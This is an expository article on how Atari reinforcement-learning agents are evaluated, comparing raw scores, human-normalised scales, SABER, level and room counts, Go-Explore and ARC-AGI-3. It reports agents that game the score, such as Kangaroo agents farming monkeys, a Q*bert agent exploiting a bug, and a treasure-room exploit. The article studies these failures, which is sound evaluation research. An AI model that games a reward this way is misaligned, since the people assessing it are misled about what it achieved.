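# Measuring intended progress in Atari games beyond the score

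## Atari games, their scores and what counts as progress

Atari 2600 games are a standard test for reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program (the agent) learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards. Researchers usually grade the agent by its score. But in many of these games the score only loosely reflects the goal, such as finding a treasure or rescuing a character, and an agent can collect many points without getting closer to it. Researchers have therefore proposed other measures, including the number of levels completed, variables from the console's memory, comparisons with human play, and automatic judges that apply one description of progress to every game.

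### The console and its research interface

Atari released the 2600 in 1977 and sold it for over a decade, during which more than 500 games came out for it. The hardware is simple. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) lists a 1.19 MHz processor, 128 bytes of RAM, a screen 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and cartridges that typically hold 2 to 4 kilobytes of game code. The joystick has nine positions, three along each axis, and the fire button is either pressed or not, so a player has 18 possible actions at any moment.

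Their paper introduced the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), a software layer on top of Stella, an open-source emulator of the console. The ALE gives the agent the current screen, takes one of the 18 actions in return, and moves the game forward. The original console ran at 60 frames per second; the emulator can reach 6,000, so an agent can gather experience about a hundred times faster than a person playing on the console. Most agents choose an action only once every four or five frames and repeat it in between. Farebrother and Castro (2024) report in *CALE* that the ALE now covers more than 100 games; they ran their own experiments on 60 of them.

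Bellemare and colleagues chose these games because they are varied, are interesting enough to represent practical problems, and were made by an independent party, so that no AI researcher could bias the test towards a favourite method. The agent should do well in as many games as possible without information specific to any one game.

The 128 bytes of RAM hold information such as the player's position, the remaining lives and the room number. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, note that the RAM and the joystick inputs together are enough to infer the emulator's next state. In principle, then, the RAM contains whatever one might want to know about the present moment of a game. The bytes are unlabelled, though, and each game uses them differently, so a person needs a separate table for each game to know which byte holds the room or the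 lives. The agents in the original ALE experiments had no such table. One of them received the raw RAM instead of the screen image and did no better than the agents that used the screen, which surprised Bellemare and colleagues.

### Reward, score and episode

At every step the ALE also gives the agent a reward. Its definition differs from game to game, but it is typically the change in points since the previous frame. The score of an episode is the plain sum of these rewards, without discounting. If *P*ₜ stands for the points on the display at time *t*, and the reward is *R*ₜ₊₁ = *P*ₜ₊₁ − *P*ₜ, the sum over an episode of *T* steps collapses:

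*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₜ₌*T* = *P*ᴛ − *P*₀

Since most games start from zero, the score is the final total. It doesn't include where the agent went or what it did to earn the points. Researchers often rescale scores to compare games because the ranges differ so much. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) gives a range of −21 to 21 for Pong and 0 to 999,900 for Chopper Command. Rescaling doesn't change how two runs of the same game rank.

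An episode begins when the ALE resets the game and ends at a natural endpoint, often the loss of the last life. Some games also need an artificial limit. In Tennis, for example, an agent can play forever by refusing to serve. Bellemare and colleagues stopped every episode after five minutes of play, or 18,000 frames. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) instead recommends ending an episode after five minutes without any reward, because an emulator bug left agents stuck in BattleZone, where more than 20 hours of random actions neither earned a reward nor ended the game.

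A limit on time without reward catches an agent that is stuck and earning nothing. It does not catch one that is stuck and earning steadily, which is the case that worried Machado and colleagues. They wrote that score, taken by itself, is "not necessarily an indicator of AI progress", because in some games an agent can maximise it by getting stuck in a loop of small rewards while it ignores what human players would consider the main goal. An agent of this sort is a looping agent. (By "progress" they meant the progress of research; from here on the word means how far a run of play has got.)

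An agent can score higher than another while making less progress through a game. Suppose an enemy reappears every two seconds and is worth 100 points when hit. An agent that stands still and hits it each time scores 15,000 points in a five-minute episode. Another agent crosses the whole level and collects eight objects worth 1,000 points each, but ranks lower because it scores only 8,000.

Common training methods can widen the gap. Many agents replace each reward by its sign (−1, 0 or 1), so that one parameter setting works across games with very different scales. The agent that stands still then receives 150 units and the traveller eight, a ratio of nearly nineteen to one, compared with less than two to one in points. Agents also usually learn from a discounted sum, in which later rewards count for less, even though researchers evaluate them on the undiscounted score. With a discount factor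 of 0.99 per decision, a reward 500 decisions away (about 42 seconds, at twelve decisions per second) keeps less than one per cent of its value, so a distant treasure has to be very large to count as much as a small reward close at hand.

We can conclude from the remark that the problem can occur, but not how often. Three of the six people who wrote it had helped build the ALE and knew the games well. But it appears in the background section of a paper on evaluation methods, and the six writers name no game and give no count of looping agents there. They also used the score for their own results in 60 games, explaining that it was the most common measure of performance.

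There is also an opposite failure, in which doing nothing is the best policy. In experiments by Bellemare and colleagues, an agent that took no action outscored the learning agents in Double Dunk, Journey Escape and Tennis. It avoided every negative reward by effectively not playing, and in such games a score of zero can be higher than the score of an agent that tries to play.

### The intended goal and three kinds of game

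The intended goal of a game is what its designer and ordinary players take the game to be about. A progress measure assigns a number to a run of play according to how far the run got towards that goal. The score also assigns a number to each run, but it works as a progress measure only where points rise with progress and with little else. The maker's manual is usually the best evidence for the intended goal, although players are free to ignore it. Bellemare and colleagues observed that people often play without trying to maximise the score.

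In some games, such as Breakout, scoring points is nearly the whole aim. The player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of coloured bricks. Atari describes the mission as smashing two walls, one brick at a time, with five balls. Each brick is worth 1, 4 or 7 points, depending on its colour, and a player who destroys both walls wins with the maximum score of 864. The second wall appears only after the first is gone, so a score of 432 means that the player has cleared exactly one wall. The score is a slightly uneven measure of progress, because a red brick is worth as much as seven blue ones, but every brick disappears when the ball hits it, so players can raise their score only by taking down more of the wall.

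According to the Farama Foundation's *Kangaroo* page in the current ALE documentation, the object of the game is "to score as many points as you can" while Mother Kangaroo rescues her baby. She climbs ladders, picks bonus fruit and punches monkeys. Each rescue leads to the next level, and, as in some other Atari games, the levels repeat until the player has no lives left. Scoring points and rescuing the baby can conflict, because an agent can profit from the fruit and monkeys along the way without completing the rescue. Most people would call the rescue the point of the game, and this discussion does too, but that is a judgement about the game and cannot be determined from what appears on the screen.

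In other games, the player has to reach a destination or hunt for treasure. Montezuma's Revenge sends an explorer, Panama Joe, through a maze of chambers in an Aztec emperor's fortress. The rules in Parker Brothers' *Montezuma's Revenge* (1984), which cover the Atari 5200, ColecoVision and home computer editions, describe the Treasure Chamber as his ultimate goal. The Farama Foundation's *MontezumaRevenge* page gives the same aim for the 2600 version. Points are awarded on a different basis. These are the values in Parker Brothers' rules, and they may differ on the 2600 cartridge.

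| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Picking up a key or a sword | 50 |
| Picking up an amulet | 100 |
| Opening a door | 300 |
| Picking up a jewel | 1,000 |
| Killing a skull | 2,000 |
| Killing a spider | 3,000 |
| Picking up a torch | 3,000 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, killing one spider earns as many points as opening ten doors, although Panama Joe has to get through the doors to reach the treasure. The scoring list includes no points for entering a new chamber or for reaching the last one.

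Even in *Montezuma's Revenge*, play continues after the player reaches the treasure room. According to AtariProtos' hobbyist page on the game, Joe has a few seconds to grab jewels in the 2600 version before he falls through the floor into the next level. Atarimania, another hobbyist source, reports that a player who keeps pushing against the right side of the room until the music stops will not fall, and can then collect as much treasure as they wish but can never leave. If the report is correct, an agent could reach the intended goal and then become a looping agent in the same room. Its score would rise without limit, while its counts of rooms and completed levels would stop increasing.

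Pitfall! is also a treasure hunt, set in a jungle, and its scoring penalizes exploration. Machado and colleagues point out that random play is more likely to bring negative rewards than positive ones, and that many simpler agents learn to stay put. An agent that never leaves the first screen can therefore outscore one that runs through several screens and meets a few hazards.

This sorting of games by aim is rough. Skiing has a finish line, but according to *Agent57* (2020), the aim is to run downhill through all the gates as fast as possible. The aim can also change within one cartridge. Some variants of Breakout are timed, and the player who clears both walls in the least time wins. The ALE has supported alternative modes of this kind since the 2017 version, so a game's name alone does not always identify the aim.

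Still, the measures that can apply depend on the kind of game. In Breakout, a tally of bricks would add little to the score. In Kangaroo, one can count rescues, but there is no last level and so no natural maximum, and a high count mixes progress with endurance. An agent that dies one ladder short of the baby also gets no credit for that climb. Montezuma's Revenge has a destination, and its publisher advertised 24 chambers in a tagline that RF Generation's *Montezuma's Revenge* reproduces, so one could conceivably measure the fraction of chambers visited. But the fortress is a maze, and Parker Brothers warn that the player may need to backtrack, so a run that has visited twelve chambers is not necessarily closer to the treasure than one that has visited eight.

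Someone has to read the manual or play the game to know which kind it is, so a measure meant for every game needs a source for this information.

### Four questions for every measure

One way to check whether a measure tracks the intended goal is to see if it ranks two runs as a player who knows the aim would. The looping agent is the obvious test case, and the agent that does not play is another. If a measure ranks either above a run that got further, it has failed in that game, however well it works in others.

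(2) Does the measure give partial credit? A yes-or-no record of whether the agent reached the treasure tracks the goal of Montezuma's Revenge very well, but it is nearly useless for comparing weak agents because they all receive zero. The score has the same weakness in this game, where an agent may need thousands of actions before its first positive reward. Partial credit requires some ordering of the states in between, and people can disagree about how to order them in a maze.

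(3) How much per-game knowledge does it need? Per-game knowledge is anything a person must write or supply separately for each game before the measure can run. A general measure would need none, since one rule would apply unchanged to all games. The score does need some, because a programmer who adds a game to the ALE has to write code that defines the reward and recognises the end of the game. That work is small and already done for the supported games. More importantly, the designers of the games decided what earns points long before anyone tested agents on them, whereas a researcher who writes down what counts as progress brings back some of the experimenter's bias that the ALE was meant to keep out.

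(4) In which games is the measure undefined? Some measures give no meaningful number for a whole class of games, and an average over 60 games can hide this if it omits those games or counts them as zeros. A room count is constant in Breakout, which has a single screen, and a count of finished games stays at zero in Kangaroo however well the agent plays.

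## The case for keeping the score

Most researchers know that an agent can collect points by repeating the same actions in a loop, but they have good reasons to report the score anyway. One is that the game designers were independent and had no learning method to favour. Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) add in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* that because the games come from outside the field, several have reward structures that work against many popular algorithms. Researchers who write their own test have little reason to include such games.

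Nearly every game also awards points, so even games as different as Kangaroo and Breakout produce the same kind of number. The ALE already reads the score, so using it takes no extra work. Scores also let researchers compare a new agent with more than a decade of results. Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2023), in *Atari-5*, counted 2,295 citations of the ALE by March 2022, against 1,275 for four rival benchmarks combined. Published tables usually list only scores, so anyone who switched to another measure would have to retrain older agents to compare new ones with them. According to *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, training one agent on 61 games takes more than a year on a single graphics processor.

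There is also some evidence that points in different games measure something in common. Aitchison and his co-authors gathered the published scores of 62 algorithms and found that a weighted combination of scores from only five games usually predicts an algorithm's median over 57 games to within about 10 per cent. A high score is therefore unlikely to reflect only the peculiarities of one game. But the finding relates scores to other scores, and it would be the same if the best agents gained points in every game without advancing. Hard-exploration games, such as Montezuma's Revenge, were among those that predicted the median poorly, because many algorithms do no better in them than random play.

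### Putting the score on a human scale

The usual refinement is the human-normalised score:

*z* = (*a* − *r*) / (*h* − *r*)

Here *a* is the agent's score, *r* is the average score of random play and *h* is the score of a reference human. Most papers take *r* and *h* from a table that Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2015. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the human as having had two hours of play. For Kangaroo, the copy of the table in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) gives 52 points for random play and 3,035 for the human. An agent that scores 1,500 gets (1,500 − 52) / (3,035 − 52) = 0.49, or 49 per cent of human level.

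The result depends on the reference table. *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025) uses a random score of 100 and a human score of 2,739 for Kangaroo, which puts the same agent at 53 per cent. The differences can be much larger in games that the 2015 table leaves out. For Elevator Action, *ANO* (2026) uses 0 and 3,000, but random play in the 2019 experiments earned 4,387 points, which would be 146 per cent of human level. Different episode rules may explain part of the gap. Someone has to supply two reference scores for each game, so normalisation needs slightly more per-game knowledge than the raw score.

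A more serious complaint is that the reference human was not very good. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* collected world records for 58 games from the Twin Galaxies website and applied the usual formula to them. The median record was 4,400 per cent of human level and the mean was 99,300 per cent. An agent at 200 per cent is better than the reference human but can still be far below the human record.

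The paper therefore proposed a new benchmark, SABER, which replaces *h* with the world record. The record for Kangaroo is 1,424,600 points, so the agent with 1,500 points drops from 49 per cent to 0.1 per cent. SABER also lets episodes run for up to 100 hours, unless the agent goes five minutes without reward. People set their records over several hours, and a short time limit makes strong agents hard to compare. In Atlantis, for example, a good agent never dies, so its score is roughly proportional to the time allowed. Several leading agents had almost identical results there because they had all reached the time limit.

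Published results looked much weaker under SABER's rules. Rainbow, a leading agent of the time, had a median of about 200 per cent on the usual scale. Under SABER, it covered 2.83 per cent of the distance from random play to the record in the median game, and it beat the record in three games. An improved version, Rainbow-IQN, reached 3.13 per cent and beat four records.

*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* extended the records to all 57 games of the standard set and found that at least 35 remained unbroken by agents in 2021. The review returned to a 30-minute limit, partly because an agent can go in circles forever in games like Kangaroo.

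### Where Atari scores stand now

These figures are now out of date. In 2020, Agent57 beat the reference human in all 57 games after 78 billion frames of experience. An agent by Kapturowski and colleagues did the same with 390 million. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* lists an agent called LBC with a mean of 11,236 per cent on the usual human scale and 76.67 per cent on SABER's, and concludes that no agent has passed 80 per cent of the best human scores on average. That conclusion holds only because SABER caps each game at 200 per cent. Without the cap, Agent57 already had a mean of 126 per cent of the best human scores, because a few enormous scores outweighed many modest ones.

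Agents that play many games with a single network are much weaker. *Test-Time Perturbation Learning with Delayed Feedback for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that one such agent reached 833 per cent of human level in Boxing but only 2 per cent in Beam Rider and 1 per cent in Asteroids.

World records and long episodes have not replaced the older convention. In October 2026, *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* still reported human-normalised scores for ten difficult games, with episodes of at most 30 minutes. The paper summarises these scores by their median, mean and interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the results.

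### Why rescaling cannot demote a looping agent

All these scales share a limitation that follows from the formula. Suppose two agents score *a* and *b* in the same game. The difference between their normalised scores is

*z*(*a*) − *z*(*b*) = (*a* − *b*) / (*h* − *r*)

As long as the human does better than random play, the denominator is positive, and the agent with more points has the higher normalised score. Replacing *h* with a world record changes the size of the gap between two agents but not which one is ahead. Some researchers cap *z* at 1, so that an agent gets no extra credit above human level. The cap can turn a lead into a tie, but it can't put the other agent ahead. The logarithm that Aitchison and colleagues apply to compress very large scores can't reverse the order either.

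One hypothetical Kangaroo agent punches monkeys on the bottom floor for the whole episode and scores 9,000. Another rescues the baby once, loses its lives on the next level and scores 4,000.

| Measure | Looping agent | Agent that finishes a level |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 9,000 | 4,000 |
| Human-normalised score | 300% | 132% |
| Human-normalised score, capped at 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of the way to the world record | 0.63% | 0.28% |
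| Logarithm of the human-normalised score | 2.48 | 2.12 |

The looping agent leads in four rows and ties in one. Choosing a different reference human would not help, because *h* and *r* are the same for both agents and do not reflect what either agent did.

The method of averaging scores over many games can change which of two agents ranks higher. According to the 2021 review, Agent57 ranks above MuZero on capped scores but below it on uncapped ones. Capping changes how much each game counts in the total, but not the order of the agents within each game. Aitchison and colleagues prove that a weighted sum of game scores with no negative weights can never rank an agent below one that it equals or beats in every game. An agent that outscored the others by looping in all 57 games would therefore still rank first.

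Longer episodes change the scores themselves and can make the problem worse. For example, one agent might earn 10 points a second by looping in a safe corner, while another finishes several levels and dies after four minutes with 8,000 points. After five minutes, the looping agent has only 3,000 points and correctly ranks second. After 30 minutes it has 18,000 and ranks first, and after SABER's 100 hours it has 3.6 million. SABER's long episodes are fairer to agents that survive by playing well, but they benefit looping agents just as much.

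### Agents that gained points without advancing

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe the problem in Kangaroo. They trained several kinds of agent on nine Atari games for 20 million frames each, with three runs per configuration. Some were ordinary deep networks that saw the screen, while others received a list of objects and the distances between them and chose actions with a human-readable decision tree.

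In Kangaroo, punching monkeys earns more total reward than climbing to the baby, and agents tended to stay on the bottom floor and fight. The deep networks and the unguided tree agents reached fairly high human-normalised scores but did not complete the levels. When the researchers added a reward based on the mother's distance from her baby, the agents completed the level every time. The agents were therefore able to make the climb, but the original score rewarded it too little.

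The experiment was small, with three runs of 20 million frames each, a tenth of the usual training length. But the 2019 study trained its agents for 200 million frames, and its Kangaroo agent similarly collected easy rewards on the first level and never tried to reach the next. The problem is still familiar enough that *JAXtari* (2026), a fast and easily modified version of the ALE, includes an option that penalises punching monkeys, though this doesn't show how often current agents fall into the habit.

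One could blame such behaviour on training, because many agents learn from clipped rewards and might behave better if they learned from the real points. In Bowling, the 2019 study found that, because of clipping, the agent learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one by one. Its low score shows that it misses points this way.

The results in *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) are harder to explain away, because the method optimised the score directly, without clipping or discounting. It used an evolution strategy, which trains a neural network in rounds. In each round, the program makes 798 copies of the current network, adds random noise to each copy's parameters and runs each copy for one episode. It then ranks the copies by total points and merges the best 50 into the next network, giving more weight to those ranked higher.

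In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and completes a level by changing the colour of every cube. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter found two strange solutions. In one, the agent collects points and then stops working on the level. It waits until an enemy is right beside it and jumps off the pyramid, and the enemy follows and dies too. The agent loses a life, but the points for the enemy are enough to earn a new one, so it can keep repeating the trick.

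The other solution exploits a bug in the game. The agent completes the first level and then jumps from cube to cube, apparently at random. The second level doesn't start, for reasons the researchers could not explain. Instead, the cubes blink and the agent gains close to a million points before time runs out. The trick is unreliable, since the same network ended with a low score in 22 of 30 test episodes.

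One of their three training runs averaged 263,242 points over 30 test episodes, which is about what eight episodes near a million and 22 poor ones would produce. That average is 1,979 per cent of human level on the usual scale. It is 11 per cent of the world record of 2.4 million, which is enough for SABER's "medium" class, a class that included few agents of the period. A reader who saw only the normalised scores would conclude that the agent was exceptionally good at Q*bert.

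In a milder case from the same experiments, the agent playing Alien picked up an item that makes it invincible, went to where enemies appear and killed them as they arrived, sometimes at the expense of the main objective. It also did not change its behavior when the invincibility wore off.

### How common such cases are

Nobody seems to have measured how often agents loop. In the 2019 study, agents settled into a loop of small rewards in Bank Heist, Elevator Action, Krull and Tutankham, as well as Kangaroo. With Q*bert and Alien, that makes seven games with a reported case, out of roughly 60 that researchers commonly use. The true number is probably higher, because people found these cases by looking at how particular agents played, and most papers publish only scores. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 surprising results from machine learning, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) remark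 that researchers seldom document such behaviour formally and mostly pass it on as anecdotes. But a case in one game doesn't show that every agent loops there. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three Q*bert runs with their method for the full time, and only one has an average score that fits the million-point bug.

A looping agent's score is misleading only when the loop earns more points than the intended play of the agents it is compared with in the table. The Bank Heist agent collected the same reappearing bonus until time ran out and finished with a poor score. In Seaquest, the agents that Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained dived to the bottom, fired left and right, and soon ran out of oxygen. Their best run averaged 2,850 points, about 7 per cent of human level, which correctly reflected their poor play.

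The score works well in games where the aim is to outscore an opponent, such as Pong, Boxing and Tennis. It also works in Breakout, where the best evolved agent used the unusual tactic of digging a hole at one side of the wall and sending the ball through it, but still earned every point by breaking bricks. In Skiing, the score is hard to learn from but measures performance reasonably well. The game deducts points for time and accounts for the gates only at the end of the run. The ordinary agents that Delfosse and colleagues trained never learned to ski, and their scores, which were below those of random play, accurately reflected that failure.

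The games with documented loops tend to have a renewable source of points, such as the monkeys that keep coming in Kangaroo, the enemy that returns in Q*bert, or the bonus that reappears in Bank Heist. An agent can stay near such a source for as long as the episode lasts.

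## Counting rooms, levels and finished games

Completion measures count the levels, rooms or whole games that an agent gets through, much as people usually describe their own progress by naming the level they reached or saying that they finished the game. A looping agent gains nothing on these measures, because punching another monkey or collecting another reappearing bonus doesn't finish anything. The Kangaroo agent that rescues the baby once therefore ranks higher by level count than the one that only fights. The million-point run in Q*bert would count as only one completed level, because the second level never started.

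Counting levels also requires less judgement from the researcher than most alternatives, because the game's designer decided where each level ends and the researcher only has to detect it.

### The layout of Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!

Most of the evidence about completion comes from two games that researchers use to test exploration. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has 24 rooms, according to *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018), and a player can finish it without visiting all of them. The game has three distinct levels. Levels after the third differ only in the timing of events and the score on the screen.

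Pitfall! has 255 rooms but only 32 positive rewards (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019, *Go-Explore*). The highest possible score is 112,000 points. Because the rewards run out, an agent can't keep collecting the same ones, so a high score means that it found much of the treasure. A score of zero is less informative, because an agent can get it by standing still or by exploring many rooms without finding anything.

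### Rooms as a result in exploration research

Agents that learn only from points usually fail to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so researchers began adding a bonus reward for reaching unfamiliar states. In 2016, Marc Bellemare and colleagues proposed a count-based bonus, which shrinks as the agent visits similar states more often. Random network distillation, which Yuri Burda and colleagues published in 2018, bases the bonus on prediction errors instead. One neural network learns to predict the output of another, which keeps its random initial settings. The predictions are poor on unfamiliar screens, so the agent receives a larger bonus there.

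The number of rooms visited is a natural measure for such work, because an agent can explore much more of the fortress without earning many more points, and walking back and forth between two rooms doesn't raise the count. Lehman and colleagues report that random network distillation visited an average of 22 rooms, with an average score of 11,347 and a maximum score of 17,500. That is nearly as many rooms as the first level contains, yet the method finished the level in only one of ten attempts.

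### How Go-Explore works

Go-Explore, which a team at Uber AI Labs announced in November 2018, produced by far the largest room and level counts of its time. Its designers thought bonus-driven agents had two weaknesses. An agent may leave a promising area half explored and forget how to get back, and its random exploratory actions may kill it on the way to a distant room. Go-Explore therefore records the places it has reached and returns to one of them before exploring further.

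The record is an archive of cells, each of which stands for a group of similar game states. For every cell, the program stores the sequence of actions that led there, the state of the emulator, the points earned so far and the length of the route. The search repeats four steps:

1. Choose a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
2. Return to it by loading the saved emulator state.
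3. Take random actions for 100 steps, repeating the previous action 95 per cent of the time.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, and replace the stored route to an old cell if the new one earns more points or is shorter for the same points.

This phase uses no neural network. It produces fixed action sequences, which fail as soon as the game behaves slightly differently. In another phase, which the researchers call robustification, a neural network learns to play from the screen, using these sequences as demonstrations. Training starts near the end of a demonstration. Each time the network matches or beats the demonstration's score from the current starting point, that point moves back a little, until the network can play from the beginning. In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues found that this worked in only 40 per cent of attempts with one demonstration, but in all five attempts with ten demonstrations.

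The researchers defined the cells in two ways. The version without domain knowledge shrinks each frame to a grey image 11 pixels wide and 8 high, with a few brightness levels, and treats frames that then look the same as one cell. The version with domain knowledge uses the character's position on a coarse grid, the room number, the level number, the keys the character holds and the rooms where it found them. For Pitfall!, it uses only the position and the room. The researchers wrote small programs to extract these facts from the screen, using their knowledge of the maps, although the console's memory also holds the room number. In both versions, the final network's only input is the screen.

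In Montezuma's Revenge, the knowledge also affects which cells the search prefers. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return then explore*, give the weight of a cell as

weight = 0.1^(*L* − *l*) × (*w* + (2 − *h*)/10 + *k*)

where *w* is a basic weight, *l* is the cell's level and *L* is the highest level found so far. The number of horizontally neighbouring cells already in the archive is *h*, so cells at the edge of the known area count for more. The last term, *k*, is 1 for the cell with the most keys at its location and 0 for the others. A cell two levels behind the furthest one keeps only a hundredth of its weight. This is a small handwritten theory of progress in Montezuma's Revenge, in which later levels matter most and keys help. It is finer than a level count, but the researchers used it to guide the search and did not grade agents with it. For Pitfall!, they found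 no similar weighting that improved the results substantially.

### What Go-Explore achieved

Without domain knowledge, the search in the first announcement found 37 rooms on average and finished level 1 in 65 per cent of runs. In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues reported an average of 35 rooms over 100 runs, with 57 per cent finishing level 1 and one run also finishing level 2. With domain knowledge, the search in the announcement found 238 rooms and finished more than nine levels on average. The trained networks went further than their demonstrations, finishing 29 levels on average, and the best of them reached level 159. The best run reported in 2019 finished 1,441 levels and scored over 18 million points.

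The table gives the average scores of the final networks.

| Publication | Montezuma's Revenge, without domain knowledge | Montezuma's Revenge, with it | Pitfall!, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman and colleagues, 2018 | 35,410 | 469,209 | over 21,000 |
| Ecoffet and colleagues, 2019 | 43,763 | 666,474 | 59,494 |
| Ecoffet and colleagues, 2020 | 43,791 | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |

In Pitfall!, the search with domain knowledge visited all 255 rooms, both in 2018 and in 2020. Without domain knowledge, the 2018 version found 22 rooms and no reward. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to the small grey images, because many rooms look identical but lie in different places. By 2020, the researchers had a version that automatically adjusted the size and brightness levels of the images, and its networks averaged 6,954 points.

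Counting screens that look different can't replace per-game knowledge in Pitfall!, because it would count two distant but identical rooms as one.

Go-Explore also gives the clearest example of a level count and a score diverging. Its search discovered the bug that lets a player stay in the treasure room of Montezuma's Revenge indefinitely. In 51 of the 57 runs in 2019 that finished level 1, the highest-scoring route exploited the bug. The researchers removed these routes before training the networks so that the bug would not inflate the scores, a step that a level count would not have required.

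### Two meanings of "solved"

In the 2018 announcement that Go-Explore had solved Montezuma's Revenge, "solved" meant that the agent finished all three distinct levels. Ecoffet and colleagues used the word to mean scoring more than a human when they claimed in 2020 that Go-Explore solved all previously unsolved Atari games. They cite earlier work that treats human performance as a major milestone. The range of games probably also explains the change. The later paper concentrates on eleven games, and Bowling, Centipede and Skiing have nothing like the three levels of Montezuma's Revenge, but all eleven could be compared with human scores. Ecoffet and colleagues still use the older meaning in one sentence, where they describe reaching the end of level 3 as completely solving Montezuma's Revenge.

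A game can be solved in one sense but not the other. Without domain knowledge, the 2020 agent averaged 43,791 points in Montezuma's Revenge, about nine times the human average of 4,753, so the game counted as solved. The 2019 agent had almost the same average. Its networks finished level 1 in 99.8 per cent of test episodes, but only one search in 100 had reached the end of level 2, let alone level 3. In Pitfall!, the agent without domain knowledge scored about 6 per cent of the available points, but this was above the human average of 6,463, so the game counted as solved.

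Comparisons with human scores also depend on which humans are chosen. The 2018 and 2019 publications compared their agents with an expert average of 34,900 in Montezuma's Revenge, more than seven times the human figure in the 2020 paper. Whether an agent finishes level 3 does not depend on that choice.

### The dispute over deterministic play

An Atari game is deterministic by default, so the same actions from the same starting point always lead to the same result. Go-Explore relied on this when it loaded saved states and stored routes as fixed sequences of actions. Loading states let it finish level 1 of Montezuma's Revenge 45 times faster than replaying the routes would have. For the tests, the researchers made the agent wait a random number of steps, up to 30, before play began, but the game was still deterministic after that.

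Many readers wrote to object that Go-Explore had explored without randomness. By 2018, some researchers were testing agents with sticky actions, where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent has just chosen. Random network distillation had also learned under randomness, so it was unclear whether its score and Go-Explore's were comparable.

Lehman and colleagues responded in two updates that December. They accepted that tests should include randomness and trained the networks again with sticky actions. The average score in Montezuma's Revenge with domain knowledge fell from 469,209 to 281,264, and the agents reached level 18. Without domain knowledge, the average was 33,836, slightly lower than before. They held their position on training, arguing that engineers often train robots in simulators they can reset at will, and that what matters in such cases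 is whether the final product copes with randomness. They conceded that some problems have no simulator and proposed separate benchmarks for the two situations.

The 2020 paper partly resolved this with a version that never loads a saved state. It learns to return to a cell by playing and can handle randomness throughout training. With domain knowledge, it averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 in Pitfall!, well above the human averages but far below the scores of the version that loads states.

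A completion count records whether an agent reached the end of a level in a particular run. An agent that replays memorised moves can get the same completion count as one that reacts to what it sees. To learn whether an agent can finish the level again, researchers have to add randomness to the test and report how often it succeeds.

### Where completion breaks down

Many Atari games, like Kangaroo, have no last level, and Montezuma's Revenge brings nothing new after level 3. The agent that reached level 159 was still alive when its time ran out. Ecoffet and colleagues found in 2020 that without the usual limit of 400,000 frames, a little under two hours of play, their agents' scores seemed to have no upper bound. One agent frequently passed 40 million points after about 58 hours. At that stage, both the level count and the score measure endurance. An evaluator could stop counting at level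 3, which would give the agents on level 159 and level 1,441 the same full marks, but someone has to play the game or read about it to choose that cutoff.

In games without levels, completion is often a cruder measure than the score. Every match of Pong ends, whoever wins, and counting only wins would treat a narrow defeat the same as a heavy one. In Skiing, an agent that misses most of the gates can still reach the finish.

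Counting completed levels also gives no credit for progress within the first level. Ecoffet and colleagues list several well-known learning methods that never finished level 1 of Montezuma's Revenge, despite up to 22 billion frames of experience. Their scores went up to 2,500, so some had presumably learned more than others, but their level counts are all zero. Random network distillation would also get zero in nine of its ten attempts, even though it explored most of the level. For most of the time researchers worked on this game, they could not have used a level count to tell whether a new idea helped.

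Counting rooms can capture progress that the score misses, but exploring more rooms doesn't always mean making more progress. In the maze of Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that takes the shortest route to the treasure may visit fewer rooms than one that wanders into every dead end. Picking up a key is often progress too, but it doesn't raise the room count. In Pitfall!, the 2018 search reached 22 rooms but collected no treasure when it had no domain knowledge. With domain knowledge, it reached every room but collected little more than half of the possible points.

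Published room counts also tend to cover a whole search rather than a single episode. Go-Explore found its 238 rooms during the exploration phase, along thousands of different routes. This total is a sensible way to compare exploration methods, but no single episode need have passed through all those rooms. Measuring progress would require counting the rooms visited in each episode.

### ARC-AGI-3: games made to be completed

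Benchmark designers can avoid the problem of missing levels by building games that have them. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents a benchmark of 135 puzzle games that an in-house studio designed for this purpose. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and takes turns by pressing one of a few keys or selecting a cell. The player is not told the rules or the aim, and the system prompt for language models states only that they are playing a game and should win. The studio's guidelines call for at least six levels per game, and each level ends when the player meets a win condition. *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in the 25 public games.

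To check that levels were hard to complete by chance, the Foundation ran programs that played at random for up to a million steps. It aimed for them to solve a level at most once in 10,000 attempts. First levels could be easier because they serve as tutorials, and in one game random play solves the first level once in 355 attempts. Ten members of the public also tried each game without instructions, and the Foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished.

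The human results also provide the scale. For each level, the Foundation ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they used, and takes the upper-median person as the baseline (third place, for instance, among four or five). If the baseline is *h* actions and the agent used *a*, the level score is

*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

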